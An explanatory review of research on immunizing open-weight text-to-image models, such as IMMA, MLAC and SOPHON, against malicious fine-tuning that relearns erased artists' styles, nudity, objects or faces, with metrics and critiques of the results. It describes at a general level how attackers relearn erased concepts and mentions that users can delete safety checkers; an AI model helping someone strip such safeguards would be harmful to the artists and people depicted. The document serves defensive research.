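# Immunizing text-to-image models against malicious fine-tuning

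## What immunization is meant to do

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further. This fine-tuning often needs only a handful of pictures. People use it to put their own dog into new scenes, but it can also teach a model a living painter's style, a stranger's face, or the sexual images that its developer tried to keep out. A developer who immunizes a model changes its weights before release and aims to make fine-tuning fail on chosen harmful concepts while keeping the model useful and trainable for everything else.

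The protection has to be in the weights because the developer loses control of everything else once the model is downloaded. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect the training data and turn a customer away. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that such filters don't apply to downloaded models and may be easy to get around anyway.

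### How a diffusion model learns to draw

Most experiments on immunizing image models use Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that follows the "latent diffusion" design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). In this design, an autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can turn a latent back into a picture. A second network, the denoiser, does the generating. It works entirely on latents because they take much less computation to process than pixels.

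One step of the denoiser's training runs as follows. Take a picture with its caption and compress the picture into a latent $x$. Draw a random time step $t$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, and mix them into $x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where a later time step means more noise and less picture. Give the network $x_t$, $t$ and a numerical encoding $c$ of the caption. The network returns its guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$, and the loss is the squared error of that guess:

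$$L(x, c; \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w_t \,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2 \,\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $w_t$ sets how much each time step counts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random time steps and noise. Training gradually adjusts $\theta$ to lower $L$ over a very large collection of captioned pictures. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise, repeatedly predicts and removes noise over many steps, and decodes the result.

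The caption enters through the cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors $\tau(y)$, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. Inside the denoiser, each location of the half-finished picture produces a query $Q$, and each text vector produces a key $K$ and a value $V$:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(x_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

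where $\varphi(x_t)$ is the denoiser's internal representation of the noisy picture and $d$ is the length of a key. A location compares its query with every key and takes in a blend of the values, weighted by how well the keys match. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ therefore govern what a word does to the picture, which makes them a natural place to teach a concept and also a natural place to block one.

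Fine-tuning trains the model on new pictures with the same loss as in its original training. Malicious fine-tuning differs from benign customization only in the pictures and captions used, so there is no separate mechanism for harmful learning that a defender could switch off.

### Three ways to fine-tune

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a fine-tuning method that ties a subject to a new word. The user collects three to five pictures of a particular dog, for example, and captions them all "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string that had little meaning to the model beforehand. Training then lowers the diffusion loss on these image-caption pairs. Ruiz and colleagues got the closest likeness by training all layers of the model, but the model then starts to draw that one dog whenever anybody asks for a dog. To counter this, they add a second loss term that keeps the model's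 output close to dog pictures it generated before fine-tuning. For Stable Diffusion, the procedure takes around 1,000 training steps, or five minutes on a single Nvidia A100 processor.

Textual Inversion, described in *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022), changes only one vector, the embedding of an invented word. The text encoder and denoiser stay fixed. The method starts from the vector of an ordinary word such as "cat" and adjusts it over 5,000 steps until prompts like "a photo of S*" reproduce the three to five training pictures. The likeness is usually weaker than DreamBooth's. When Ruiz and colleagues asked people which method better reproduced the identity of an object or pet, they chose DreamBooth in 68% of the comparisons and Textual Inversion in 22%, with the rest undecided.

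LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix $\theta$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns by $\theta + AB$, where $A$ is $n \times r$, $B$ is $r \times d$, and the rank $r$ is small. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning would adjust 1,000,000 numbers. With rank 4, a common choice in attacks on immunized models, $A$ and $B$ hold 4,000 numbers each, so the attacker trains 8,000, or 0.8% of the full count. At a fixed rank, this percentage falls as the matrix grows. On the language model GPT-3, according to Chan and colleagues, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by four orders of magnitude and appeared to perform about as well as full fine-tuning. LoRA doesn't specify what to teach the model, so people often combine it with DreamBooth's captions and call the mixture DreamBooth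 LoRA.

The three methods pose different problems for a defender. Textual Inversion leaves the protected weights unchanged, so the defence holds if the attacker can't find a word vector that makes the model generate the concept. LoRA adds a correction on top of the protected weights. Full DreamBooth can overwrite any of the protected weights, including those the defender altered.

### Concept erasure, and why concepts come back

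Developers could already remove a concept from a trained model through concept erasure, which fine-tunes the model until the concept's name no longer produces the concept. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is the usual example. The common method trains the model to respond to the unwanted prompt as it would to another prompt, often an empty one. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, write the goal as $p(\tilde{x} \mid c'; \theta_{-c'}) \approx 0$. Given the prompt $c'$ for the erased concept, the edited weights $\theta_{-c'}$ should have almost no chance of producing any picture $\tilde{x}$ that the original model would have generated for it.

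That condition covers the model as released, but not what it draws after a few hundred more training steps. An attacker's fine-tuning set pairs the erased name with pictures of the concept, which is the link that erasure broke. The attacker probably has little to rebuild, because erasure tries to leave neighbouring concepts intact. A model that has lost "parachute" can still draw fabric, ropes and sky. In Zheng and Yeh's test on ten kinds of object, an image classifier recognized the erased object in 1.3% of the erased models' pictures, and in 45.5% after LoRA fine-tuning with three passes over 20 pictures. This relearning led some researchers to look for erasure that survives later training, and led Zheng and Yeh to develop IMMA, which makes the model a poor starting point for the attacker's fine-tuning.

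### Other safeguards, and who carries the burden

Licences and safety checkers do not limit what a model can learn. Stable Diffusion's licence has users promise not to use the model for "the purpose of harming others", but a malicious user can ignore it. A safety checker is a separate program that screens finished pictures and blocks the offensive ones. The developer provides it, but it runs on the user's computer, so the user can delete it. Zheng and Yeh cite a Reddit tutorial that promises to remove the filter in five seconds.

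Glaze and MIST protect the pictures rather than the model. An artist runs the software on a painting before publishing it, and the software adds noise too faint for viewers to mind. A model trained on the altered painting learns a distorted version of the style. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung et al., 2023) does the same for photographs of people. Its best-performing algorithm alternates between training a stand-in for the attacker's model and adjusting the noise to raise the stand-in's loss. On one set of face photographs, the share of generated pictures in which a face detector found no face rose from 7% to 63%.

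This kind of protection resembles immunization closely. Both simulate an attacker and then change something so that the simulated attacker's training goes wrong; in one case the pictures change, in the other the weights. What differs is who has to act. With protective noise, every artist and every private person must treat every picture before it goes online. Pictures already in circulation stay exposed, and *Anti-DreamBooth* treats a mixture of clean and altered pictures as an especially hard case, since the attacker's model can learn from the clean ones. The noise can also wash out. Zheng and Yeh found that ordinary JPEG compression undid MIST's protection, whereas IMMA held up once they had included compressed pictures in its training. (They were testing a competitor to their own method, but they note that MIST's creators had reported the same weakness.)

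The main attraction of immunization is that it moves the work of protection to the developer, who does it once for everybody. But the developer has to decide which concepts to protect and needs example pictures of them, so an artist the developer never thought of is left unprotected. Immunization also covers only one release, and people still have copies of older, unprotected models.

### Three requirements

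In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) list three requirements for an immunized model. It should keep the original model's quality on ordinary prompts. Harmful fine-tuning should fail, whatever feasible data and training method the attacker picks. Benign customization should still work, ideally as well as it does on the original model.

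Preventing malicious fine-tuning, preserving image quality and allowing benign customization are each trivial on their own. A developer who releases the model unchanged keeps all of its quality and capacity for benign customization, but stops no attacker. Replacing the weights with random numbers stops any attacker who has only 20 pictures and an afternoon to train, but makes the model useless. Milder versions of that second failure happen in practice. Zheng and Yeh tried raising the diffusion loss on the harmful pictures without simulating the attacker's training. They immunized a model against a wooden pot in this way, then used DreamBooth to teach it a purse. This should have worked normally, but the purse pictures came out badly degraded.

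Meeting two of the three isn't enough either. A model that still produces beautiful images but can't learn anything new stops the attacker, but it also gives up much of the reason for publishing weights. Chan and colleagues note that, among other benefits, accessible fine-tuning lets outside researchers study models by modifying them and lets small communities adapt a model to needs its developer would never get round to serving.

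The requirement that harmful fine-tuning fail is also by far the hardest to verify, because it includes the words "whatever feasible". A defender can test only a limited number of attacks, and an adaptive attacker can choose one that wasn't tested. Attackers who depart from the defender's simulation have turned out to be the field's main difficulty. Immunization also can't make the harmful result impossible, since someone with enough images and computing power could train a new model from scratch. It can only make that result harder to achieve, so a method is best judged by how much harder it makes it, and for which attackers.

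### Measuring protection

To test whether an attack worked, researchers fine-tune the model, generate images, and compare them with reference images of the target concept. Three similarity measures are common.

CLIP similarity uses a network trained to match pictures with captions. The network turns each picture into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors of a generated and a reference picture, averaged over pairs. DINO similarity does the same with a network trained on unlabelled pictures. Ruiz and colleagues prefer DINO for judging a particular subject, because CLIP is not trained to distinguish two things that fit the same description, such as two different yellow clocks. LPIPS compares an image-recognition network's internal responses to the two pictures, patch by patch. It measures distance, so papers report 1 − LPIPS to make a higher number mean a closer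 likeness, as on the other two scales.

In practice, none of these scores spans its full range. When Ruiz and colleagues compared real photographs of a subject with other real photographs of the same subject, CLIP similarity averaged 0.885 and DINO similarity 0.774, so those are the practical ceilings for their collection. The floor matters more, because a poor likeness can still get a respectable-looking CLIP score. In one experiment, they ran DreamBooth without specifying what kind of thing the subject was, and the model had trouble learning it. DINO similarity fell from 0.744 to 0.303 (59%), while CLIP similarity for the same pictures fell from 0.853 to 0.607 (29%).

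Researchers measure sexual content by counting detections from a nudity detector. The usual one, NudeNet, looks for exposed body parts and can find several in one picture. In Zheng and Yeh's test set, the original Stable Diffusion produced 351 pictures with a total of 454 detections. The count depends on the detector's confidence threshold, which Zheng and Yeh set low, at 0.05, so it is meaningful only when compared with another model's count at the same threshold.

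To express protection as one number, Zheng and Yeh introduced the Similarity Gap Ratio, or SGR. The researcher runs the same attack twice, on the model without immunization and on the model with it, and measures the likeness $M$ that each attack achieves:

$$\mathrm{SGR} = \frac{M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with}}}{M_{\text{without}}}$$

An SGR of zero means that immunization made no difference, and a negative value means that the attacker did better on the immunized model. Li and colleagues give the underlying similarities for IMMA against an attacker who teaches the model Van Gogh's style with LoRA:

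| Measure | Without immunization | With immunization | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.8298 | 0.8002 | 3.6% |
| DINO | 0.4883 | 0.3521 | 27.9% |
| 1 − LPIPS | 0.6292 | 0.4946 | 21.4% |

For CLIP, the SGR is (0.8298 − 0.8002) / 0.8298 = 0.036, or 3.6%. Papers quote figures like the average over the three measures, which is 17.6% here, but the individual values vary widely. An SGR of 20% on DINO means a very different amount of damage from 20% on CLIP, so comparing two methods only makes sense on the same measure.

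A viewer might notice the DINO gap of 0.136 here, since a difference of around 0.1 accompanied a clear preference among human judges in Ruiz and colleagues' study. But those judges were looking at pets and household objects, so the figure may not apply to painting styles.

A more basic limitation of SGR is that a model that produces pure noise after fine-tuning scores very well, because noise looks little like a Van Gogh. The defender can accept this result for the harmful concept, and *Anti-DreamBooth* explicitly counts awful picture quality as a success. But a high SGR doesn't show whether the model has become unable to learn only Van Gogh's style or anything at all. Only a separate test, using the same fine-tuning method on benign pictures, can show which has happened.

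The ratio can also mislead when the attack is weak even without immunization. In Zheng and Yeh's experiments, the generated images showed that DreamBooth had failed to learn a chair and a lighthouse even on the original model, so IMMA had no successful attack to weaken. Its SGR was still negative for both the chair (−14.7% on DINO) and the lighthouse (−7.4%), as though immunization had helped the attacker.

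## 2022–2023: making a model a poor starting point

To control what a model can learn after its release, a defender has to account for the attacker's training when setting the weights. The technique for this came from meta-learning, in which one round of training prepares a model for another. One such method, MAML, searches for starting weights from which a few steps of fine-tuning are enough to learn a new task. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reversed this goal in *Self-Destructing Models*, searching for starting weights from which fine-tuning on a harmful task works poorly. Their paper first circulated in 2022 and dealt with a small language model. A year later, Zheng and Yeh applied the same idea to image models with IMMA.

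### Blocking a task in a language model

Henderson and colleagues call their goal task blocking, and they judge success by comparison with an attacker who doesn't use the released model at all. Suppose the attacker has a set $D_n$ of $n$ labelled examples of the harmful task and can pick any fine-tuning procedure $f$ from a set $\mathcal{F}$, whose size reflects the attacker's budget. If $M$ measures performance on the task, the advantage of the released weights $\theta$ over random weights $\theta^r$ is

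$$\mathcal{E}^n_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

If this is zero or less, the attacker gains nothing by downloading the model. A defender can't reasonably ask for more, because the attacker can always start from random weights. The definition suits an attacker who has little data. An attacker with plenty of data might succeed from any starting point. For that case, Henderson and colleagues propose measuring how much computation the released weights save, but they didn't test this.

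Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates an attack in every round of training. An inner loop adds a small output layer for the harmful task to the current model and fine-tunes the combination for $K$ steps. An outer loop then measures the harmful-task loss $\ell^h_k$ after each step $k$, along with the loss $\ell^d$ on a task the model should keep, and updates the starting weights:

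$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \left( \ell^d - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^h_k \right)$$

Because of the minus sign inside the bracket, each update lowers the loss on the desired task and raises the loss that remains after the attacker fine-tunes the model. The algorithm also trains the simulated attacker's output layer and learning rate in the attacker's favour, so that the defence doesn't train against a weak opponent.

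Raising a loss can backfire when the harmful task has only two possible answers. A classifier that is always wrong has a very high loss, but an attacker can make it perfect by swapping its labels. MLAC therefore lets the simulated attacker optimally rescale the classifier's outputs before the outer loop measures the loss. This improved blocking modestly.

The experiment used short professional biographies labelled with the person's occupation and gender. Henderson and colleagues wanted a model that could identify occupations but couldn't learn to identify gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their" because otherwise even a randomly initialized model learned the gender task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so a pretrained model had almost no advantage to remove. They used MLAC to train BERT-tiny, a very small language model, for 50,000 steps. The attacker tried 50 fine-tuning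 configurations, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of frozen layers. Henderson and colleagues repeated this search six times and let the attacker tune these settings on the full evaluation set, which a real attacker with few examples couldn't do.

At every dataset size, the blocked model learned to predict gender about as well as a randomly initialized one. An older method, which removes gender information from the model's internal representation without simulating any fine-tuning, had no apparent effect on what the attacker could learn. The number of simulated steps also mattered. With 16 simulated steps, the attacker ended up close to the random model's performance, despite taking up to 1,000 fine-tuning steps.

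The blocked model still learned to identify occupations, and it did better than the original BERT-tiny when trained on few examples. But MLAC's training had already included this task, as Henderson and colleagues point out. Benign customization would require the model to learn harmless tasks outside that training, which they didn't test.

MLAC worked less well in a later test on a much larger model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) adapted it to the language model Llama-3-8B as a comparison for its own method. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, the undefended model scored 70.5%. The MLAC version scored 31.2% before any attack and 50.6% on average after fine-tuning attacks, so the attacker recovered a good part of the lost ability. For hazardous chemistry, the average after attacks was only 33.6%. The biology and chemistry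 versions were also worse at general knowledge, scoring 49.1% and 47.8% against 67.3% for the undefended model. Success at blocking one classification task in a tiny network is therefore weak evidence of how the same method will behave in a large generative model.

### IMMA's objective

IMMA, which Zheng and Yeh posted in November 2023 and published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, is a max-min program:

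$$\max_{\theta \in S} L_A(x'_I, c'; \theta, \phi^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi^\star = \arg\min_{\phi} L_A(x'_A, c'; \theta, \phi)$$

$L_A$ is the loss of the attack that the defender simulates, which can be LoRA, DreamBooth or Textual Inversion. $\phi$ stands for the parameters that attack trains, and $c'$ is the encoded prompt for the harmful concept. In the inner problem, on the right, the attacker holds the released model fixed and looks for the $\phi$ that best fits the attacker's pictures $x'_A$. In the outer problem, the defender changes the model's weights $\theta$, but only those in the set $S$, so that the attacker's best $\phi$ still gives a high loss on a second sample $x'_I$ of the same concept.

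Under LoRA, $\phi$ consists of the matrices $A$ and $B$, which together form a small correction to the weights $\theta$. The defender looks for weights $\theta$ for which no such correction can easily make the model generate images of the concept.

MLAC's update included a desired-task loss, but IMMA's program has no counterpart to it. Nothing in the formula penalizes damage to other concepts. Whatever protects them has to come from the choice of $S$, the number of steps and the learning rate. (SOPHON, a 2024 method, alternates its blocking steps with steps that preserve ordinary performance.)

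### The algorithm, line by line

An exact solution would require a complete simulated attack for every small change to the model, which is far too expensive. Zheng and Yeh approximate it with ten lines of pseudocode:

1. Start from the pretrained weights, $\theta^0 = \theta^p$.
2. Set up the attacker's numbers $\phi^0$ as the chosen attack would. For LoRA, this means new matrices $A$ and $B$.
3. Begin a loop of $I$ rounds, with $i$ as the round number.
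4. Draw two batches of concept pictures, $x'_A$ for the simulated attacker and $x'_I$ for the defender.
5. Start the attacker from $\phi^{i-1}$, its result in the previous round.
6. Train $\phi$ on $x'_A$ to lower the attack's loss, and call the result $\phi^i$.
7. Where the attack trains some of the model's own weights, copy their new values from $\phi^i$ into $\theta^{i-1}$.
8. Move the weights in $S$ in the direction that raises the loss on $x'_I$: $\theta^i_S = \theta^{i-1}_S + \alpha \nabla_\theta L_A(x'_I, c'; \theta^{i-1}, \phi^i)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.
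9. End the round and return to line 4, unless it was the last.
10. Output the immunized weights $\theta^I$.

In practice, line 6 takes one gradient step. An attacker who started from scratch every round would learn very little in one step, so the defender would be training against a weak attack. Line 5 avoids this by carrying $\phi$ over between rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the simulated attacker has taken 1,000 steps, though the model underneath it has changed slightly before each one. Zheng and Yeh found that the inner training converged faster this way, and they suspect this is because the model changes so little between rounds.

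The shortcut makes the simulated attacker different from a real one. A real attacker downloads the final weights and starts with a new $\phi$, while the simulation follows a single attacker through a long series of intermediate versions of the model. MLAC's inner loop, by contrast, fine-tunes for several steps from the current weights of the model being protected. Read literally, the update in line 8 also holds $\phi^i$ fixed while changing $\theta$, so it doesn't account for how a different $\theta$ would have led the attacker to a different $\phi^i$.

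Line 7 matters for DreamBooth, which trains the model's own weights. It copies the trained weights into the model, which adds a little of the forbidden concept before line 8 trains the model against it. LoRA and Textual Inversion train only newly added parameters, so there is nothing to copy.

Zheng and Yeh limit $S$ to the cross-attention layers, reasoning that these combine the concept's text features with the image. They chose this set by experiment, and it leaves most of the denoiser unchanged. An attacker who uses full DreamBooth isn't limited to these layers.

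Immunization takes about as much computation as the attack it simulates. Zheng and Yeh needed six minutes and 15 GB of memory on one Nvidia A30 processor to immunize a model against LoRA, using 1,000 steps with one picture each. A developer could easily do that for one concept, but the computation increases with every concept and type of attack the developer wants to cover.

### What happens without the simulated attacker

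To see which parts of the algorithm were necessary, Zheng and Yeh removed them one at a time and attacked each resulting model with DreamBooth. Without line 5, the simulated attacker started over in every round, and the real attacker learned the target concept. The same happened without line 7.

Without the simulated attacker, the method becomes plain loss maximization, which ruined later pictures of a purse when used to immunize a model against a wooden pot. The diffusion loss is a squared error with no upper limit, so training can keep raising it by damaging features that every picture needs. Line 7 of the full algorithm may prevent this. In each round, it copies in weights that have just been trained to draw the pot better, which probably keeps the model closer to a working state.

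Leaving out the simulation therefore had opposite effects in the two projects. The attacker could still learn the blocked task in Henderson and colleagues' language model, while benign customization also suffered in Zheng and Yeh's image model. But the evidence for the image model is thin, consisting only of CLIP curves for the two removed lines and sample pictures of a purse for plain maximization.

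### Relearning erased styles and objects

The main experiments start from models that had already been through concept erasure. Zheng and Yeh took Stable Diffusion 1.4, used ESD to erase one of eight artistic styles or ten kinds of object, immunized the erased model against LoRA, and then attacked it with LoRA. The defender and the attacker each trained on a different set of 20 images, all generated by the original Stable Diffusion from the target concept's prompt. This setup favours the defender, whose simulated attacker had practically the same kind of data as the real one. A forger using scans of an artist's actual paintings would have a different kind of data.

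Immunization reduced the likeness for all eight styles. The mean SGR was 5.9% on CLIP, 24.1% on DINO and 23.8% on 1 − LPIPS. (These are averages of the results for individual artists; the averages in Zheng and Yeh's text are slightly lower.) The weakest result on CLIP was 1.2%, for the illustrator Kirbi Fagan, and the strongest on DINO was 39.6%, for Thomas Kinkade. The gap stayed roughly constant over 20 passes through the attacker's pictures, so training longer within that range didn't let the attacker catch up. Individual values are uncertain. For Van Gogh, Zheng and Yeh report 18.4% on DINO, while Li and colleagues later reported 27.9%.

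Objects allow a clearer test because an image classifier can detect whether the object is present. Zheng and Yeh generated 500 pictures per model and counted how many the classifier assigned to the right category. The table gives the percentages after three passes of LoRA training on the erased object, along with the accuracy on the nine other objects before and after immunization.

| Erased object | Relearned without IMMA | Relearned with IMMA | Other objects before IMMA | Other objects after IMMA |
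|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 2.0 | 0.2 | 72.0 | 46.4 |
| Garbage truck | 40.8 | 7.6 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| Gas pump | 63.4 | 0.0 | 62.7 | 39.8 |
| Chain saw | 15.2 | 0.8 | 79.3 | 52.5 |
| English springer (a dog) | 15.6 | 0.8 | 67.2 | 49.6 |
| Golf ball | 22.4 | 0.0 | 56.4 | 36.7 |
| Church | 73.4 | 11.8 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| French horn | 80.2 | 0.4 | 64.9 | 57.6 |
| Parachute | 91.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 58.9 |
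| Tench (a fish) | 50.8 | 0.4 | 78.0 | 55.5 |
| **Average** | **45.5** | **2.2** | **70.6** | **49.3** |

Against this attack, the protection was nearly complete. With IMMA, the classifier found the erased object in 2.2% of the pictures on average, close to the 1.3% before the attack. The most striking case was the parachute, which came back in 91% of the pictures without immunization and in none with it. The cassette player provides little evidence of protection, because fine-tuning with LoRA barely restored it even on the unprotected model.

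The last two columns show that accuracy on the other objects, which the model was not meant to forget, fell from 70.6% to 49.3%, a relative drop of 30%. An ordinary user would notice this right after downloading the model, without fine-tuning it.

Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation and describe the trade as roughly 43 points on the target for 20 points on other concepts. However, the 43.3 points of protection are for one object, while the 21.3-point loss is an average over nine others, which lost about 192 points in total. The results also varied widely by target. Immunizing against the French horn gained 79.8 points of protection, and the other objects lost 7.3 on average. For the garbage truck, the gain was 33.2 and the average loss was 38.3. In four of the ten cases (cassette player, garbage truck, chain saw and springer), the other objects lost more on average than the target gained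 in protection.

A developer may still accept that trade if the concept is harmful enough. Slightly worse images of golf balls, for example, might be acceptable in a model that can't relearn abuse imagery. But these figures come from immunizing against a single concept, and a developer would have a long list. Zheng and Yeh immunized one model against a castle, a chair and a guitar in turn. Textual Inversion then failed to learn any of them, but Zheng and Yeh note that other concepts may suffer more than after a single immunization. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024) later treated IMMA as a single-concept method and addressed immunizing against several concepts at once.

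### Relearning nudity

For nudity, Zheng and Yeh started from a model trained with ESD to avoid it. They gave the simulated attacker 50 nude pictures with their prompts and the real attacker another 50, then tested the attacked models, with and without IMMA, on 251 further prompts. They report that, compared with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attacked model produced about 60% fewer nudity detections without IMMA and about 80% fewer with it.

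IMMA therefore halved the number of detections after the attack. This is a weaker result than for the objects, and the attack was also weak, since even the unprotected model reached only 40% of the original level. The comparison also omits the erased model's count before the attack. IMMA stopped relearning completely if erasure had left 20 detections per hundred, but the attacker still made considerable progress if it had left five.

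The detector also counts body parts that few people would call sexual, so a lower count could partly reflect fewer bare feet or bellies. Bellies, armpits and feet account for 239 of the 595 detections in Zheng and Yeh's breakdown by body part, though they give the total as 454.

### Learning a new subject

In a second set of experiments, the attacker used four to six real photographs to teach ordinary Stable Diffusion something new, such as a particular car or purse, rather than something it had once known. The experiments covered ten subjects, and the test prompt placed each one on a beach. Zheng and Yeh used different invented words in the simulation and the attack, because a defender can't know which word an attacker will choose. In these tests, the simulated and real attacks were always of the same type.

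| Attack | Mean SGR on CLIP | Mean SGR on DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 9.1% | 36.6% |
| DreamBooth LoRA | 6.6% | 27.7% |
| DreamBooth | 2.3% | 12.0% |

Protection was weaker when the attacker could change more of the model. Textual Inversion was impaired most, while full DreamBooth lost only 12% of its likeness to the subject on DINO. That average is low partly because of the chair and the lighthouse, the two subjects with negative SGRs, which DreamBooth had failed to learn even on the original model. Without them, the DreamBooth averages rise to 4.1% on CLIP and 17.7% on DINO, still the lowest of the three attacks. Some other subjects also had almost no protection. The SGR on DINO was 0.75% for a motorbike under DreamBooth and 0.52% for the purse under DreamBooth LoRA.

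Human judges rated immunization much more favourably. In a study with 30 participants, each person saw four reference pictures and chose between an image from the immunized model and one from the unprotected model. All 30 chose the unprotected model's pictures as the better match, both for relearned styles and for new subjects. However, the question combined likeness with picture quality, so an immunized model could lose by producing an ugly but recognizable picture of a purse. The comparison also doesn't measure how much likeness remains in the worse picture, which would matter to a person whose face an attacker has copied. Zheng and Yeh tested faces with DreamBooth LoRA and report that the immunized model could no longer reproduce the target person, but they support this with sample pictures rather than measurements.

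IMMA's designers also compared it with MIST, which adds protective noise to pictures, on the same subjects. Under Textual Inversion, MIST protected the purse and the glasses but not the car. In seven of the ten cases, most of the 30 participants preferred the image from the run without MIST, which suggests that the noise did some damage. MIST didn't stop DreamBooth. IMMA did better in this comparison, but its own designers ran the test, used MIST's default settings, and applied MIST to household objects and vehicles, although its creators had designed it to prevent the imitation of paintings.

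A developer can't know which fine-tuning method an attacker will pick, so it matters whether protection against one method carries over to another. Zheng and Yeh immunized a model against DreamBooth and attacked it with Textual Inversion, then did the reverse. They judged IMMA effective both times, but again only from sample pictures. The second case is more worrying, because DreamBooth can change the model's weights and the simulated Textual Inversion attack can't. A few pictures aren't enough to show that IMMA works there, especially since DreamBooth's outputs kept most of their likeness even when the model had been immunized against DreamBooth itself. Attackers in later studies differed from IMMA's simulation in many more ways.

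### Does benign customization still work?

IMMA is supposed to let users teach the model everything except the target concept. To test this, Zheng and Yeh introduced the Relative Similarity Gap Ratio (RSGR):

$$\mathrm{RSGR} = \frac{M(x^o_A, x^o_I) - M(x_A, x_I)}{M(x^o_A, x^o_I)}$$

$x_A$ and $x_I$ are pictures of the target concept from models fine-tuned without and with immunization, and $x^o_A$ and $x^o_I$ are the same for other concepts. $M$ is again a similarity such as CLIP or DINO. RSGR measures how much more alike the two models' pictures are for the other concepts than for the target. It averaged 47.2% on DINO under Textual Inversion, 34.9% under DreamBooth LoRA and 28.3% under DreamBooth, and was positive for every subject. Zheng and Yeh conclude that IMMA protects the target "without hurting the adaptability" for other concepts.

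A positive RSGR only means that immunization changed the other concepts less than the target, so that conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose the similarity between the two models' pictures is 0.9 for the other concepts and 0.6 for the target. RSGR is then (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9, or 33%. If the similarities are 0.6 and 0.4, RSGR is also 33%, although immunization has altered the benign pictures as much as it altered the harmful ones in the first example. A defender could also raise the score by damaging the target further, without improving benign customization.

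RSGR also doesn't use the photographs that the user wanted the model to learn. It compares the two models' outputs only with each other, so it doesn't measure whether either resembles the user's dog. A high RSGR therefore doesn't guarantee protection. When the attacker used DreamBooth LoRA on the purse, RSGR was 24.7% because the two models drew different pictures, but immunization reduced the likeness to the real purse by only 0.52%, as measured with DINO.

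RSGR would have been close to zero if immunization had changed every concept equally. For most subjects it was well above zero, so the damage was concentrated on the target. This does not settle how much damage to benign concepts a developer should tolerate, and the field had no agreed standard for that. Zheng et al. later wrote in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* that a precise definition of an immunized model was still unclear.

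A direct test would apply the ordinary SGR to benign subjects such as the user's dog, for which the ideal score is zero.

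## 2024: non-fine-tunable learning

Zheng and Yeh judged IMMA by running the same attack on an unprotected model. That comparison leaves out attackers who ignore the released model and train a new one. In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) aim to make fine-tuning a protected model on a forbidden task take at least as much effort as training from scratch. They call methods with this aim non-fine-tunable learning. The idea grew out of non-transferable learning, which blocks a task only until someone fine-tunes the model.

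### Non-transferable learning

*Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) aims to protect image classifiers as intellectual property. An owner might want a classifier to work only on the kind of picture a customer has paid for, or might want to identify a stolen copy, for example by showing that it fails on any picture with a secret pattern laid over it. The paper mentions one use closer to safety, a recommendation system trained on adults' data that wouldn't work for teenagers.

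The method needs labelled pictures from a source domain, where the model should work, and from a restricted domain, where it should fail. Training then lowers

$$L = L_S - \min\left(\beta,\; \alpha \cdot L_A \cdot L_{\text{dis}}\right)$$

$L_S$ is the classification loss in the source domain, $L_A$ is the loss in the restricted domain, and $L_{\text{dis}}$ measures the distance between the network's internal representations of the two domains. Because of the minus sign, training raises $L_A$ and $L_{\text{dis}}$. The formula caps their scaled product at $\beta$ because the product could otherwise grow until it swamped $L_S$. Wang and colleagues added the distance term because the network could otherwise learn its wrong answers in the last layers alone, and a few labelled pictures would be enough to repair those layers.

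In one test, an ordinary network trained on digits with varied backgrounds also classified 97.0% of plain handwritten digits correctly. With non-transferable learning, accuracy on the plain digits was 11.7%, close to guessing, while accuracy on the source domain, the digits with varied backgrounds, fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%. Six methods for removing watermarks from models failed to remove this restriction, but those attacks used source data. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) note in their survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* that most work in this field ignored the more direct attack, fine-tuning on the restricted domain.

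Deng and colleagues ran that attack. They used non-transferable learning to stop a classifier trained on ten categories of photograph from classifying CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.3% before the attack and 11.7% after one epoch, which is one pass through the training data. It rose to 72.5% after five epochs and 84.4% after 20, nearly the same as the unprotected model's 84.8%.

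### The objective

SOPHON aims to produce a model that keeps its performance on its original task, performs poorly in the restricted domain as released, and still performs poorly there after fine-tuning. Like Henderson and colleagues, Deng and colleagues define success by comparison with an attacker who starts from random weights. If fine-tuning the protected model gives a result between those of training from scratch and fine-tuning the original model, they count it as a partial success for the attacker.

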